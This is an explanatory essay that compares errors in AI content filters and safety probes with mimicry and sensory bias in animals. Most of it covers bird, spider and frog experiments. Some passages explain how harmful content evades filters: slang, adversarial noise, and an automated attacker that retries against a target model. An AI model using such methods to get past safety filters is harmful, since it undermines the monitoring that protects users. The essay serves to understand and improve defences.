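# Spurious cues in AI content filters, and what research on animal mimicry says about them

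## What mimics, receivers and content filters are

A content filter is a learned classifier that blocks or flags text, images or other material. Social platforms use filters on posts, and AI companies use them on the requests people send to a model and the answers it generates. A filter classifies an item by features that were associated with harmful or harmless material in its training data. It makes a mistake when an item has features typical of one kind of material but belongs to the other.

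Animals make the same kind of mistake. A bird that has learned to avoid black-and-yellow insects also avoids a stingless fly with wasp markings, and a songbird that accepts any egg of roughly the right colour and pattern can end up raising a cuckoo. Biologists call such resemblances mimicry and have studied them since 1862, when the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates proposed an explanation for why distantly related butterflies in the Amazon look alike.

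### The three roles

Mimicry involves a mimic, an original that it resembles, and a receiver, which is the animal that perceives the mimic and acts on what it perceives. Biologists usually call the original the "model", which is awkward when also discussing AI models. Font (2018), in *Mimicry, Camouflage and Perceptual Exploitation*, defines mimicry as a resemblance that benefits the mimic by causing a receiver to misidentify it, and that evolved or persists because of this effect. The last condition excludes resemblances due to common ancestry or chance.

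In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal resembles a dangerous or distasteful one, and predators avoid it. Hoverflies that resemble wasps are a classic case. The hoverfly is the mimic, the wasp is the original and an insect-eating bird is the receiver. Some hoverfly species are near-perfect copies of wasps, others are rough approximations and some show no mimicry at all, according to Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*.

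Aggressive mimicry serves attack instead of defence. The soil fungus *Arthrobotrys oligospora* traps nematodes, which are tiny worms, and gives off a scent that attracts the females of several species. Gronquist, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *A male-derived volatile sex pheromone in Caenorhabditis nematodes*, detected the same compound in the air above cultures of *C. remanei* males but not females. The concentration in the male cultures fell within the range that attracted females in behavioural tests. The fungus is therefore the mimic, the male worm the original and the female the receiver.

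Other aggressive mimics avoid alarming their prey rather than luring it. Some hamlets, which are predatory reef fish, look to human divers like harmless species that swim nearby. In *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, Pierotti, Wandycz and colleagues (2020) modelled how two such pairs would look to the small gobies and shrimp that hamlets eat. The results were consistent with mimicry for the butter hamlet and a butterflyfish, but not for the black hamlet and a damselfish. The receiver, here the prey, may not see a likeness that is obvious to people, and only the receiver's perception affects whether the mimic eats.

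The third case is egg mimicry. Brood parasites such as cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which then raise the young. Many hosts have evolved to recognise and throw out foreign eggs, and many parasites have evolved eggs that look like the host's. According to *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, at least 60% of cuckoo eggs mimic those of one or more host species. The match need not be complete. In Africa, the cuckoo finch parasitises a small warbler, the tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs have fine scribbled lines that the finch's eggs lack. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* reports that painting scribbles onto cuckoo finch eggs did not change how prinias responded to them.

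Müllerian mimicry and camouflage by background matching are related to these but distinct. In Müllerian mimicry, several well-defended species share one appearance, so the warning is true of all of them. Background matching prevents a receiver from detecting an animal, whereas a receiver detects a mimic but takes it for something else. By this criterion, masquerade, as when a caterpillar looks like a twig, is a form of mimicry, because the predator perceives the caterpillar but misclassifies it.

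Biologists disagree about whether error is essential to mimicry. Dalziell and Welbergen (2016), in *Mimicry for all modalities*, require only that the receiver perceive the similarity and benefit the mimic as a result. They do not require misidentification or deception. Font keeps deception but defines it as a perceptual error, which may or may not harm the receiver. His definition is more useful for filters because a filter's error is simply a wrong label.

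### Mimicry and sensory bias

A signal can also work on a receiver without resembling anything in particular. It can exploit a sensory bias, which is a readiness to respond to some stimuli that exists before any signal makes use of it. Many plant-eating insects prefer yellow to green, because yellow surfaces strongly excite their green-sensitive receptors while suppressing the blue-sensitive ones. A yellow object therefore acts as an exaggerated leaf. Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?*, tested whether a yellow-green sundew, a plant with sticky traps, benefits from this preference. They set out adhesive cards in four colours, and the yellow ones caught the most hemipterans, the insect order that includes aphids and whiteflies. The plant caught proportionally more flies and fewer hemipterans than the yellow cards did, so colour cannot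 fully explain its diet. Tagawa and colleagues point out that exploiting a bias, unlike mimicry, does not require a specific original to resemble.

Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, similarly distinguish traits that reproduce another object's sensory information from traits that exploit a receiver's perceptual shortcuts. They suggest that the first kind needs less tailoring to a particular receiver, since a faithful copy should fool any receiver that relies on the same information, while the second depends on the quirks of one sensory system. Whether filters follow the same pattern would depend on how many quirks they share, and filters trained on similar data may share many.

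Sensory traps, signals that trigger a response which evolved for another purpose such as feeding, have features of both, and so does the fungus's scent. The scent also attracts *C. elegans*, a relative of *C. remanei* whose males do not seem to make the compound. Gronquist and colleagues suggest that this response may be left over from an ancestor, or that the worms may mistake the scent for food. The same signal may therefore be mimicry towards one receiver but fit the term only loosely towards another.

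### How an embedding-based filter works

Most modern filters work on an embedding of the input rather than directly on its words or pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input, and similar inputs get similar lists. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one such filter, LionGuard 2, for the Singapore government, and it is small enough to follow from end to end.

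The input is a piece of text, either a user's message on its way to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply on its way back. An embedding model, in this case one of OpenAI's, converts the text into 3,072 numbers. A much smaller classifier then converts those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest design the classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into that range:

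*s* = σ(*w* · *e* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *e* is the embedding, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *s* the score. LionGuard 2 replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network, which has one output for "unsafe" overall and others for six categories of harm. The filter then treats the text as harmful if *s* is at or above a threshold, τ. Tan and colleagues evaluated LionGuard 2 with τ at 0.5.

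The classifier was trained on about 26,000 labelled examples, while the embedding model was left unchanged. The classifier therefore cannot recover any distinction that the embedding has lost. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from six different models, and its F1 scores on Singlish, the local mixture of English, Chinese and Malay, ranged from 44.6 to 88.1. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls with both false positives and false negatives.

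A miss is a harmful item that the receiver accepts, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it rejects. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

Training teaches a filter to use whatever features separate the labelled examples, even if they have nothing to do with harm. A spurious cue is a feature that went with a label in the training data but does not determine it, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one. Suppose most of the harmful examples came from angry forum threads and most of the harmless ones from customer-service chats. Politeness would then predict harmlessness in the training data, and a polite request for something dangerous would get too low a harm score. Black and yellow stripes are a similar cue for stings. They go with stings often enough to be worth heeding, but a fly can have the stripes without a sting.

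The last step is the action, which doesn't have to be a block. On the social network Bluesky, each moderation label has a default consequence: the app hides the post, shows a warning in front of it or just displays the label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited this system, which combines automatic labelling with human review. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in 1,000 posts drawn at random, they judged 4.5 times as many posts harmful as the service had labelled, which means that it caught only about 22% of them and that missed posts were a much bigger problem than wrong labels.

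### Classifiers, guard models and probes

LionGuard 2 takes the first common form, a classifier on embeddings. Image filters and safeguards for image generators use this design too. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a filter for pictures with captions. A small network takes embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text, and produces a probability that the filter compares with a threshold. Its developers note that the filter performs statistical classification "rather than explicit reasoning about intent or context". In *InGuard* (2026), a safeguard for image generators, the classifier uses the same prompt embeddings that guide the generation of the picture. It grades each prompt separately for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. The safeguard blocks prompts with the highest grades for pornography or gore, and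 sends those with lower grades to a step that makes the output safer.

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. It reads the conversation and a written policy, then writes a verdict. The instructions for *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, list categories such as violence, fraud and privacy violations, and require a category and a numerical risk score whenever content is unsafe. Guard models are large for filters. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares its own compact system with guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, while LionGuard 2's classifier has fewer than one million, not counting the embedding model beneath it.

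The third form is the probe, a small classifier that takes a larger model's internal activations as input. Activations are the numbers a language model computes at each of its layers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) collect the activations from a layer near the middle of the model, combine them into one score for the whole prompt, and trigger a safety measure if the score exceeds a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, whereas using a second language model of similar size as the filter could double it. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

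If a probe averages over all the tokens in a very long document, a short harmful passage barely changes the score. This is perhaps the closest thing in this field to background matching. Kramár and colleagues addressed the problem with probe designs that use the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text instead of the overall average.

Probes can also run continuously. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe that gives a new score at every token, so it can raise an alert in the middle of an answer. They compared it with a text monitor, a separate language model that checks the conversation. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor 72.7%. The usual finding, which Alfano and colleagues also report, is that a probe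 on its own is less accurate than a language model used as a classifier. They attribute their different result to a more elaborate probe and the size of its training set, which had over a million labelled passages.

### Inputs that look like real data

Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The photographs and sentences people produce occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, which machine-learning researchers picture as a curved surface, or manifold. An input is on-manifold if it lies where real data lie. A fluent paragraph from a crime novel is on-manifold, even if a filter flags it for describing a poisoning. So is an unedited photograph of sand dunes whose colour and curves resemble skin.

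With pixel noise, by contrast, someone with access to an image classifier can calculate a tiny change to every pixel that shifts the score but that people can't see. No camera would produce that pattern, so the altered picture lies slightly off the manifold of ordinary pictures. A defender might be able to smooth the noise away or detect it as an anomaly. The dune pictures have no noise to remove, and the error comes from what the filter has learned about ordinary pictures. Mimicry is like the dune case, because a hoverfly is an ordinary insect.

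A filter can have one kind of robustness without the other. Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, stray punctuation and changes of case, a mild textual counterpart of noise, to a Singlish test set. LionGuard 2's F1 fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation filter fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The OpenAI filter's larger weakness was its low score on unaltered Singlish. In one demonstration, unsafe content in everyday local slang, with no added corruption, got past both a chatbot's own safety training and the OpenAI filter.

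### Who gains from which mistake

The closest counterparts to harmful content that deceives a filter are the parasite's egg and the aggressive mimic, because all three succeed by being accepted. The hoverfly, the most familiar mimic, is a poorer match because it benefits when a bird rejects it.

| Case | Mimic | Original | Receiver | Mimic gains from | Receiver's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
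| Batesian mimicry | Hoverfly | Wasp | Insect-eating bird | Rejection | False alarm |
| Aggressive mimicry | Nematode-trapping fungus | Male nematode | Female nematode | Acceptance | Miss |
| Egg mimicry | Cuckoo finch egg | Prinia egg | Prinia | Acceptance | Miss |
| Harmful content that passes | Request for help with an attack | Request for help with defence | Filter | Acceptance | Miss |
| Input made to trigger a false alarm | Harmless text with marks of harm | Harmful text | Filter | Rejection | False alarm |

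The fourth row follows the cybersecurity case. Kramár and colleagues describe harmful prompts there as very similar to common and valuable defensive requests, so the original is easy to identify. The fifth row is closer to the Batesian case, but only a loose match. A hoverfly that a bird rejects survives, whereas a blocked message is lost and any gain goes to the person who sent it. That person might want to overwhelm human reviewers with alerts or make a service useless to its customers. Alfano and colleagues warn that a service becomes unusable if its monitor blocks too many conversations.

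The comparison rests on two assumptions. The first is that the receiver decides on partial information. A bird sees the outside of an insect only briefly and cannot test for a sting without risking one. A filter has the text of a request but not the purpose behind it, and in the cyber policy that Alfano and colleagues apply, purpose separates legitimate network scanning from malicious scanning.

The other assumption is that some process selects or optimises the sender's signals for the response they get from the receiver. In nature that process is natural selection, and for AI systems it is a person or program that tries variations and keeps those that work. Alfano and colleagues built such a program to generate training data. Given a harmful objective, it tries an approach, observes the target model's response, then either follows up or goes back and tries something else. Against a model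 with fixed defences, it achieved half of 100 objectives within 30 queries each, and 84 within 256. Without such a process, a harmful request may still resemble a harmless one, but only by chance, as two unrelated beetles might. A filter's miss rate on such requests is a poor guide to its miss rate against senders who adapt to it.

Neither assumption involves intention. Font states that deception in the biological sense does not depend on awareness or on the mimic's cognitive abilities. A fungus that smells like a male worm has no nervous system, so it cannot intend to deceive.

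## Which cues predators use to tell prey apart

Insect-eating birds mostly learn from experience which insects to avoid. Some are wary of stripes from birth, but *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes such biases as typically weak and easily overwritten by learning. After attacking an insect, a bird becomes more willing to attack others that look like it if it got a meal, and less willing if it was stung. But the bird sees the insect's colour, stripes, size and narrow waist all at once, so it can't tell from a single sting which of them to watch for.

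### Salience and reliability

What a bird learns about a cue depends on the cue's reliability and its salience. Reliability is how well the cue predicts the outcome. If every striped insect in a wood stings and no plain one does, stripes are perfectly reliable there. Salience is how strongly the bird attends to the cue, whatever its reliability. Even if a wasp's colour and waist predicted a sting equally well, a bird could learn the colour within a few encounters and hardly notice the waist.

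A model that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 makes the distinction precise. It treats learning as the correction of errors. Each cue *i* has a strength *V*ᵢ, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each encounter, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V*ᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − Σ*V*)

Here λ is the outcome (say 1 for a sting and 0 for none), αᵢ is the salience of the cue and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected.

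Suppose that colour has a salience of 0.4 and pattern 0.1, that β is 1, and that every wasp has both. The first sting raises colour to 0.4 and pattern to 0.1. Because the total is now 0.5, the second sting is half as surprising and adds only 0.2 and 0.05. Learning stops when the total reaches 1, with colour at 0.8 and pattern at 0.2, even though both cues were equally reliable. This is called overshadowing: a salient cue is learned at the expense of others that are equally informative. The bird could have learned the pattern fully, though more slowly, if it had been the only cue. A harmless fly with only the wasp's colour therefore gets most of the wasp's protection, while a fly with only its pattern gets little.

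A cue's reliability matters because the bird adjusts the cue's strength in proportion to how much each meal surprises it. If harmless insects share the wasp's colour but lack its pattern, each one the bird eats weakens colour as a cue and leaves pattern unchanged. After enough such meals, the bird comes to rely on the pattern. A salient but unreliable cue can therefore dominate at first and weaken later, provided that the bird keeps having experiences that correct it. The simplest method for training a linear classifier similarly changes each weight in proportion to the error.

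### Overshadowing in birds

The best-known test of this idea in mimicry used blue tits and artificial prey that varied in colour, pattern and shape. Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, trained the birds to discriminate between prey types and then offered them partial mimics. The birds avoided mimics that matched only in colour about as much as perfect mimics. Mimics that matched only in pattern or only in shape gained nothing. Yet the birds could perceive and learn each of the three traits separately, and they learned colour fastest. They had been able to see the pattern all along. (In the worked example a pattern mimic keeps a little protection. The blue tits gave it none, perhaps because a faint expectation of a bad meal doesn't stop a hungry bird.)

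If salience is what matters, changing it should change how good a mimic has to be. A follow-up by the same group, *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits* (2015), gave blue tits prey with two colour traits, black and blue. A mimic needed both traits to survive well when the birds found them about equally salient, but only the blue one when blue was more salient.

The reason predators usually rely on colour first is less certain. Rubin and Kawahara suggest that pattern and shape are unreliable because they change with distance and viewing angle. If so, birds would attend to colour because it has been dependable in general, though it may not be dependable for telling a particular fly from a particular wasp. How much a cue stands out can also depend on whether it predicts a good or bad outcome. In *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry* (2018), David Kikuchi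 and Anna Dornhaus let bumblebees forage on artificial flowers. The bees ignored the other cues when blue was paired with sugar, but not when it was paired with an aversive taste.

Predators can still favour colour as a cue weeks after learning to tell prey apart. Szabó, Bělová and Exnerová (2024), in *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory*, trained wild-caught great tits on two paper baits. A plain cyan bait covered a piece of mealworm, and a magenta bait with a black pattern covered a piece soaked in bitter quinine. Few warning-coloured insects are cyan or magenta, so the birds had little earlier experience to draw on. Four weeks later, some birds chose between the original baits, and others between two that differed only in colour or only in pattern.

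Birds with only the colour cue chose which bait to try first about as well as birds with the full signal. Birds with only the pattern did worse than those with the full signal, though they had an extra handicap, since both of their baits were cyan, the colour that had meant food. The birds still remembered the pattern, however. Those with both cues touched the bitter bait less often than birds with either cue alone, so they seem to have used the pattern when deciding whether to try the second bait. Overshadowing can leave a weaker cue partly learned, as in the worked example. Some psychologists go further and argue that an animal learns both cues, and that the stronger one suppresses its response to the weaker at the moment of decision.

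Predators may make more use of a weaker cue as they gain experience. The great tits had 40 training trials with only two kinds of prey, which gave them time to notice more than the colour. Wild birds in a tropical forest had much less time to learn, and in *Avoidance of an aposematically coloured butterfly by wild birds*, a distasteful butterfly's black-and-white pattern without colour had no detectable effect on their attacks. Pattern may start to matter later in learning, according to the same article.

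### Printed insects between fly and wasp

Paper baits are good for separating one cue from another, but a wasp differs from a fly in many small ways at once. Taylor and colleagues therefore scanned real flies and wasps, blended the scans on a computer and printed the results in coloured plastic at life size. A 75% wasp is three quarters of the way from a fly to a common wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size. To the human eye, the best blends look considerably more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does. The method lets researchers test what would happen to mimics that evolution has not produced.

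The first predators tested were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. Three feeding stations each held a grid of small dishes with opaque lids, and an insect printed on each lid was the only clue to what was inside. During training, every dish with a fly on its lid held a mealworm, and those with wasps were empty. The fly was a species that doesn't mimic wasps. On the first day the birds had no preference, and 47% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each station had flies on them. By the last three days of the three-week training, this had risen to 88%.

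Taylor and colleagues then added nine blends and copies of two kinds of hoverfly, all with mealworms. The birds could open the dishes in any order, so the researchers measured protection by how late the birds opened each one. From the start, the birds opened the least wasp-like insects first, and they improved with practice until their choices settled after about ten days. Over 3,071 presentations, they opened the wasps later than every other kind of insect, including the 75% wasps. But they also opened the 75% wasps later than blends of 50% or less, although all the blends hid the same food. So the resemblance delayed the birds even though they could tell a very good mimic from a wasp.

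The birds may have taken the plastic models for insects or just for coloured markers on a lid, and the difference matters here. In another season, Taylor and colleagues trained birds on printed plastic flies and wasps, then replaced half of the models with dead insects. The birds opened the lids with plastic flies first and those with real flies next, and treated plastic and real wasps alike. They could evidently tell plastic flies from real ones, but they still applied what they had learned from the plastic models to the real insects.

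A second experiment, in the following winter, tested whether a mimic might benefit from looking halfway between two dangerous species. At three of six stations, a solitary wasp was unrewarded as well as the common wasp. Some of the rewarded mimics were blends of the two wasps, and others exaggerated the ways one wasp differs from the other. Protection fell with distance from the nearest wasp, and a halfway blend did no better than an exaggeration equally far from its nearest wasp. Because all the birds met all the insects, the experiment doesn't show whether a halfway mimic would benefit where different predators have learned to avoid different wasps.

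These experiments changed every feature at once. To find out which features matter, Taylor and colleagues moved to the laboratory and tested newly hatched domestic chicks. They trained the chicks on pairs of dishes, one with a fly and a mealworm and the other with a wasp and no mealworm, until each chick chose the fly at least 13 times out of 16. They then presented thirty chicks with 31 combinations of shape, pattern, colour and size, where each feature could match the fly, the wasp or a midpoint between them.

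The chicks opened every dish, so the evidence is how long they hesitated. The median delay was 0.86 seconds for the training fly and 1.28 seconds for the wasp. The difference is small, but a live fly can escape in less time. Colour had the clearest effect, and the chicks waited longer the more wasp-like it was. Size came next, even though the fly and the wasp differed by only 2 mm in length. Pattern and shape had weaker effects. In most of the best-fitting statistical models, the effects of size and colour were additive, but in one of the top five, size had an effect only when colour was at least halfway to the wasp's. The chicks' behaviour therefore fits a ranking of cues better than complete overshadowing, in which they would have ignored everything but colour. These results come from the better learners, because Taylor and colleagues excluded 12 chicks that never reached the training standard.

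This ranking would explain why a hoverfly can have the right yellow but the wrong stripes. Ant mimics show a similar imbalance. *Mimetic accuracy and co-evolution of mimetic traits in ant-mimicking species* (2022) compared more than 70 of them and found that they match ants more in colour and movement than in shape and size. One possible reason is that predators pay more attention to colour and movement. Another is that colour and behaviour are more flexible than body shape, so a spider may be able to evolve an ant's colour more easily than its waist.

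### The eye of the beholder

A mimic that looks crude to a biologist may look accurate to the animal that hunts it. Biologists call this the "eye of the beholder" explanation of imperfect mimicry. Taylor and colleagues tested it by showing praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders the same series of blends between a fly and a wasp. Because these predators are hard to train with hidden food, the researchers prodded them with a printed wasp on a thin rod. This paired wasps, but not flies, with an unpleasant experience.

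| Predator | Cost of a mistake about a wasp | Measure of protection | Blends treated like a wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great tit | Lost time | Order of opening | None, even at 75% |
| Jumping spider | Prod | Few approaches, displays and attacks | 75% |
| Praying mantis | Prod | Delay before striking | 50% and above |
| Crab spider | Prod | Few approaches, displays and attacks | About 50% and above |

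Protection from mantises rose sharply between the blends that were 25% wasp and those that were 50% wasp, which were protected about as well as a real likeness. Jumping spiders have sharp sight and better colour vision than mantises, and a blend had to be closer to a wasp before it affected them as much. The crab spider results are less clear. Each spider saw only one insect, and *How 3D-Printed Insects, Curious Birds and Clever Spiders Helped Us*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that crab spiders did not respond at all until a motor moved the printed insects.

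A hoverfly species whose main enemies are mantises could therefore evolve only a rough likeness, while one that mostly meets birds would continue to be selected for accuracy. The samples were small, with eight mantises from three species, and the prod makes it harder to compare mantises fairly with birds. A mantis may have been responding to risk as much as to appearance.

Prior learning also affects how a predator judges a likeness. Szabó, Váňová and colleagues (2025), in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, taught great tits to reject photographs of ants and accept photographs of ordinary spiders. One group saw only black ants, and the other saw both black and black-and-reddish ones. Both groups then saw eight species of spider that mimic ants. *Micaria sociabilis* is reddish but is not shaped much like an ant. Most birds that knew only black ants attacked it, while birds that had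 learned about reddish ants tended to leave it alone. The difference was weaker on the second day. *Myrmarachne formicaria*, which is also reddish but has an accurate ant shape, fared about equally well with both groups.

Szabó and colleagues also compared the birds' rejections with accuracy ratings that people had given the same photographs. The correlation was 0.80 among birds that had seen the more varied ants and −0.06 among birds trained on black ants, though both groups were the same species. With only eight mimics these correlations are rough, but they suggest that how accurate a mimic looks to a predator depends on the predator's experience as well as its eyesight.

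### Unable to see the difference, or no reason to act on it

Crude mimicry can persist because receivers can't see the difference between a mimic and its original, or because they see it but have no reason to act on it. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* predicts that if selection for accuracy has relaxed, mimics and originals should differ in their traits while receivers respond to both alike, as with the unused scribbles on prinia eggs. This pattern helps to establish that a difference doesn't matter to the receiver, but not why, because an animal behaves the same way whether it can't see the difference or ignores it. To find out which, an experimenter has to give the animal a reason to act on the difference and see whether it begins to respond.

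Experiments with birds suggest that they can perceive differences between mimics and the animals they resemble but don't always use them. The great tits told 75% wasps from wasps when they were rewarded with a mealworm for doing so, and Kazemi and colleagues' blue tits learned about pattern and shape when they had to rely on those cues. Chittka and Osorio had argued earlier that mimics might be fully protected even when predators can distinguish them from the originals. This can happen through overshadowing, in which a bird that already avoids wasps by their colour learns little about their stripes.

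Results from the second winter in the Cambridge wood support the same conclusion. At first, the birds strongly preferred the fly dishes. Over about ten days that preference weakened until it was lower than in the first winter, although the fly and the common wasp were the same. Five of the regular tagged birds took part in both experiments, and they are very unlikely to have lost the ability to see a fly. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the new mimics, all based on wasps, were hard enough to tell apart that the birds became less motivated to try. If so, the two explanations overlap, because a difference that takes effort to see is also less often worth looking for.

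The mantis results fit the poor-eyesight explanation better, but they don't prove it. The printed flies gave mantises neither food nor a prod, so a mantis had little to gain from recognizing that a half-wasp was harmless. Nobody has yet shown how well mantises can tell these insects apart when doing so benefits them.

A predator may also fail to use a difference that it could see and would benefit from using, because it never collects the evidence. McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, call this information limitation. They recorded the walking paths of Australian ants, ant mimics and other small arthropods, and trained a statistical classifier to separate ants from prey. When the training data included mimics, the classifier recognised 74% of the mimics as prey. When the data contained only ants and non-mimics, as it would for a predator that avoids anything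 doubtful, the figure fell to 56%. Body outlines showed a similar but smaller effect. For outlines seen from above, the classifier recognised 99% of mimics as prey when trained with mimics and 85% when trained without them.

The less informed classifier did better on ants, mistaking only 3% of them for prey, compared with 47% for the fully trained one. A predator that stays ignorant about mimics misses some meals but is rarely bitten, so it may have no reason to learn more. McLean and Herberstein also simulated a predator that learns only from the animals it attacks. It came to identify over 70% of mimics as prey when they made up a third of all the animals it met, but attacked 58% when they made up 5%. A rare mimic can be safer than a common one of the same quality because the predator seldom makes the mistake that would teach it the difference.

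The feeding-station experiments are strong evidence about which insects great tits can tell apart, but weaker evidence about which flies they would eat in summer. Conditions for telling the insects apart were nearly ideal, because the insects sat still, side by side, and the same birds could come back day after day. It was also winter, when the birds had probably not met a live wasp for months, and a bird that opened a wasp dish lost only a little time, in which another bird might take a mealworm. Tom Sherratt, an evolutionary ecologist who was not involved in the work, made a similar point in Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can't fool birds*: a real wasp can hurt a bird, so wild birds might be less willing to approach its mimics. However, in Kikuchi and Dornhaus's experiment, increasing the penalty for mistakes did not change how bumblebees visited the imperfect mimics.

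## Sensory biases and the signals that exploit them

A mimic gains by becoming more like its original, as the printed insects did. But a receiver also responds to things unlike anything it has met, and it can respond more strongly to them than to anything familiar.

### Peak shift

The simplest case is called peak shift. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking at a light of one colour and nothing for pecking at a slightly different one. Put the colours on a line, with the rewarded colour at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. The bird generalises from both lessons: it becomes readier to peck at colours near 0 and less ready to peck at colours near −1. If both effects fade with distance along a bell curve, and the second is half as strong as the first, the response to a colour *x* is

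response(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5 · exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

At 0 the response is about 0.70 instead of 1, because the rewarded colour is close enough to the unrewarded one to weaken the response. For a colour slightly to the right of 0, the first curve is almost as high, because it is flat at its top, but the second curve is lower, because it is at its steepest there. The response therefore peaks at 0.74, at about *x* = 0.29. Every colour between 0 and just under 0.6 gets a stronger response than the colour at 0, which was the only one rewarded with food.

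The size of the shift depends on how similar the two training colours are. With the unrewarded colour at −2, the peak moves back to about 0.11. This fits *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, which describes peak shift as most prominent when the stimuli are very alike. A second unrewarded colour at +1 removes the shift, because the two negative curves push the peak equally in opposite directions. *When time matters* gives this as the standard explanation of why training with unrewarded stimuli on both sides produces no peak shift, and cites an experiment on people that found none.

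Pigeons trained with coloured lights show the effect, and *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* explains it with the same kind of sum, adding a positive bell curve for the rewarded wavelength to a negative one for the punished wavelength. The effect can be small. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees learned two stimuli and were then tested with six. They responded about as strongly to an untrained stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one as to the rewarded one. In the worked example, too, the best untrained colour scores only about 6% higher than the trained one.

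Peak shift differs from following a rule. A person who has learned the rule "choose the bluer light" would keep choosing bluer lights without limit, whereas the curve above falls beyond its peak. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift emerges when something makes it hard for people to use a rule.

By the same logic, a bird that has learned to eat flies and avoid wasps might avoid an insect with exaggerated wasp features even more strongly than it avoids real wasps. The second Cambridge experiment did not test this, because its insects exaggerated the differences between one wasp and another, not those between a wasp and a fly.

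### Hidden preferences

Peak shift needs two similar stimuli that differ along one dimension. In 1993 the biologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist argued more generally that evolution and learning adjust a receiver's responses only to the stimuli it meets. Its recognition system must still produce some response to every other stimulus, and some of these unadjusted responses may by accident be stronger than the response to the familiar signal. Arak and Enquist called these stronger responses "hidden preferences". A preference stays hidden until a mutation produces a signal that triggers it, and that signal has an advantage from the start.

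Researchers trained small artificial neural networks to respond to one kind of signal and not to others. Some unfamiliar signals then produced a stronger response than the signals used in training, which showed that the networks could have hidden preferences. In models of this kind, networks trained on the same target can also develop different hidden preferences. Two populations of one species might therefore evolve different ornaments in the same environment only because their recognition systems happened to develop differently.

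Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such networks were a poor guide to animals. The networks had few units and connections and processed one-dimensional patterns. Dawkins and Guilford argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals might not closely parallel peak shift in animals. They also suspected that the networks' stronger response to symmetrical patterns, which some biologists had offered as an explanation for symmetrical ornaments, was an artefact of how the models were set up. They did not object to larger networks that capture known properties of real visual systems.

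Defenders replied that the networks' simplicity helped their case. If even a tiny network responds strongly to signals it was never exposed to, a system with more dimensions and connections should have more such responses. This is a convincing argument that hidden preferences exist, but it doesn't show what they are. To explain a long tail, a biologist needs evidence of a preference for long tails in particular, and a network unlike a bird's visual system can't provide it.

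### Networks compared with animals

One way to meet the objection is to compare a network's responses with those of a real animal. Phelps and Ryan (2000), in *History influences signal recognition*, did this for the túngara frog, a Central American species whose females find mates by their calls. They evolved artificial networks to recognise the frog's present call, but varied the history by which the networks reached it. They then tested the networks on many unfamiliar calls and compared the results with experiments in which live females approached loudspeakers. Networks with different histories recognised the frog's own call equally well but responded differently to unfamiliar ones, so a receiver's success with familiar signals reveals little about its response to new ones. The networks whose history resembled the frog's ancestry predicted the females' choices best.

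The frogs are strict about some features of a call and lax about others. A male's basic call is a whine, to which he can add short "chucks" that make it more attractive. According to *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation*, a natural chuck adds energy above 1,500 Hz, but an artificial chuck with only lower frequencies can produce the same preference. This had suggested that females simply respond to total sound energy. If so, calls with chucks should have raised activity in at least some of the brain regions that respond to the frog's calls. The researchers examined eleven of these regions and found no such increase, although half an hour of continuous calling may have driven activity to its maximum with or without chucks. The mechanism behind this well-established preference is still uncertain.

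The mechanism behind sensory bias is clearer in crickets. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* models song recognition in the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*. Some of the model's neurons respond less and less as a tone continues. This suppression probably evolved to save energy or to make recognition less sensitive to loudness. As a side effect, it biases the cricket towards songs with short pulses and long pauses, so the bias can be explained without assuming that such songs have any advantage.

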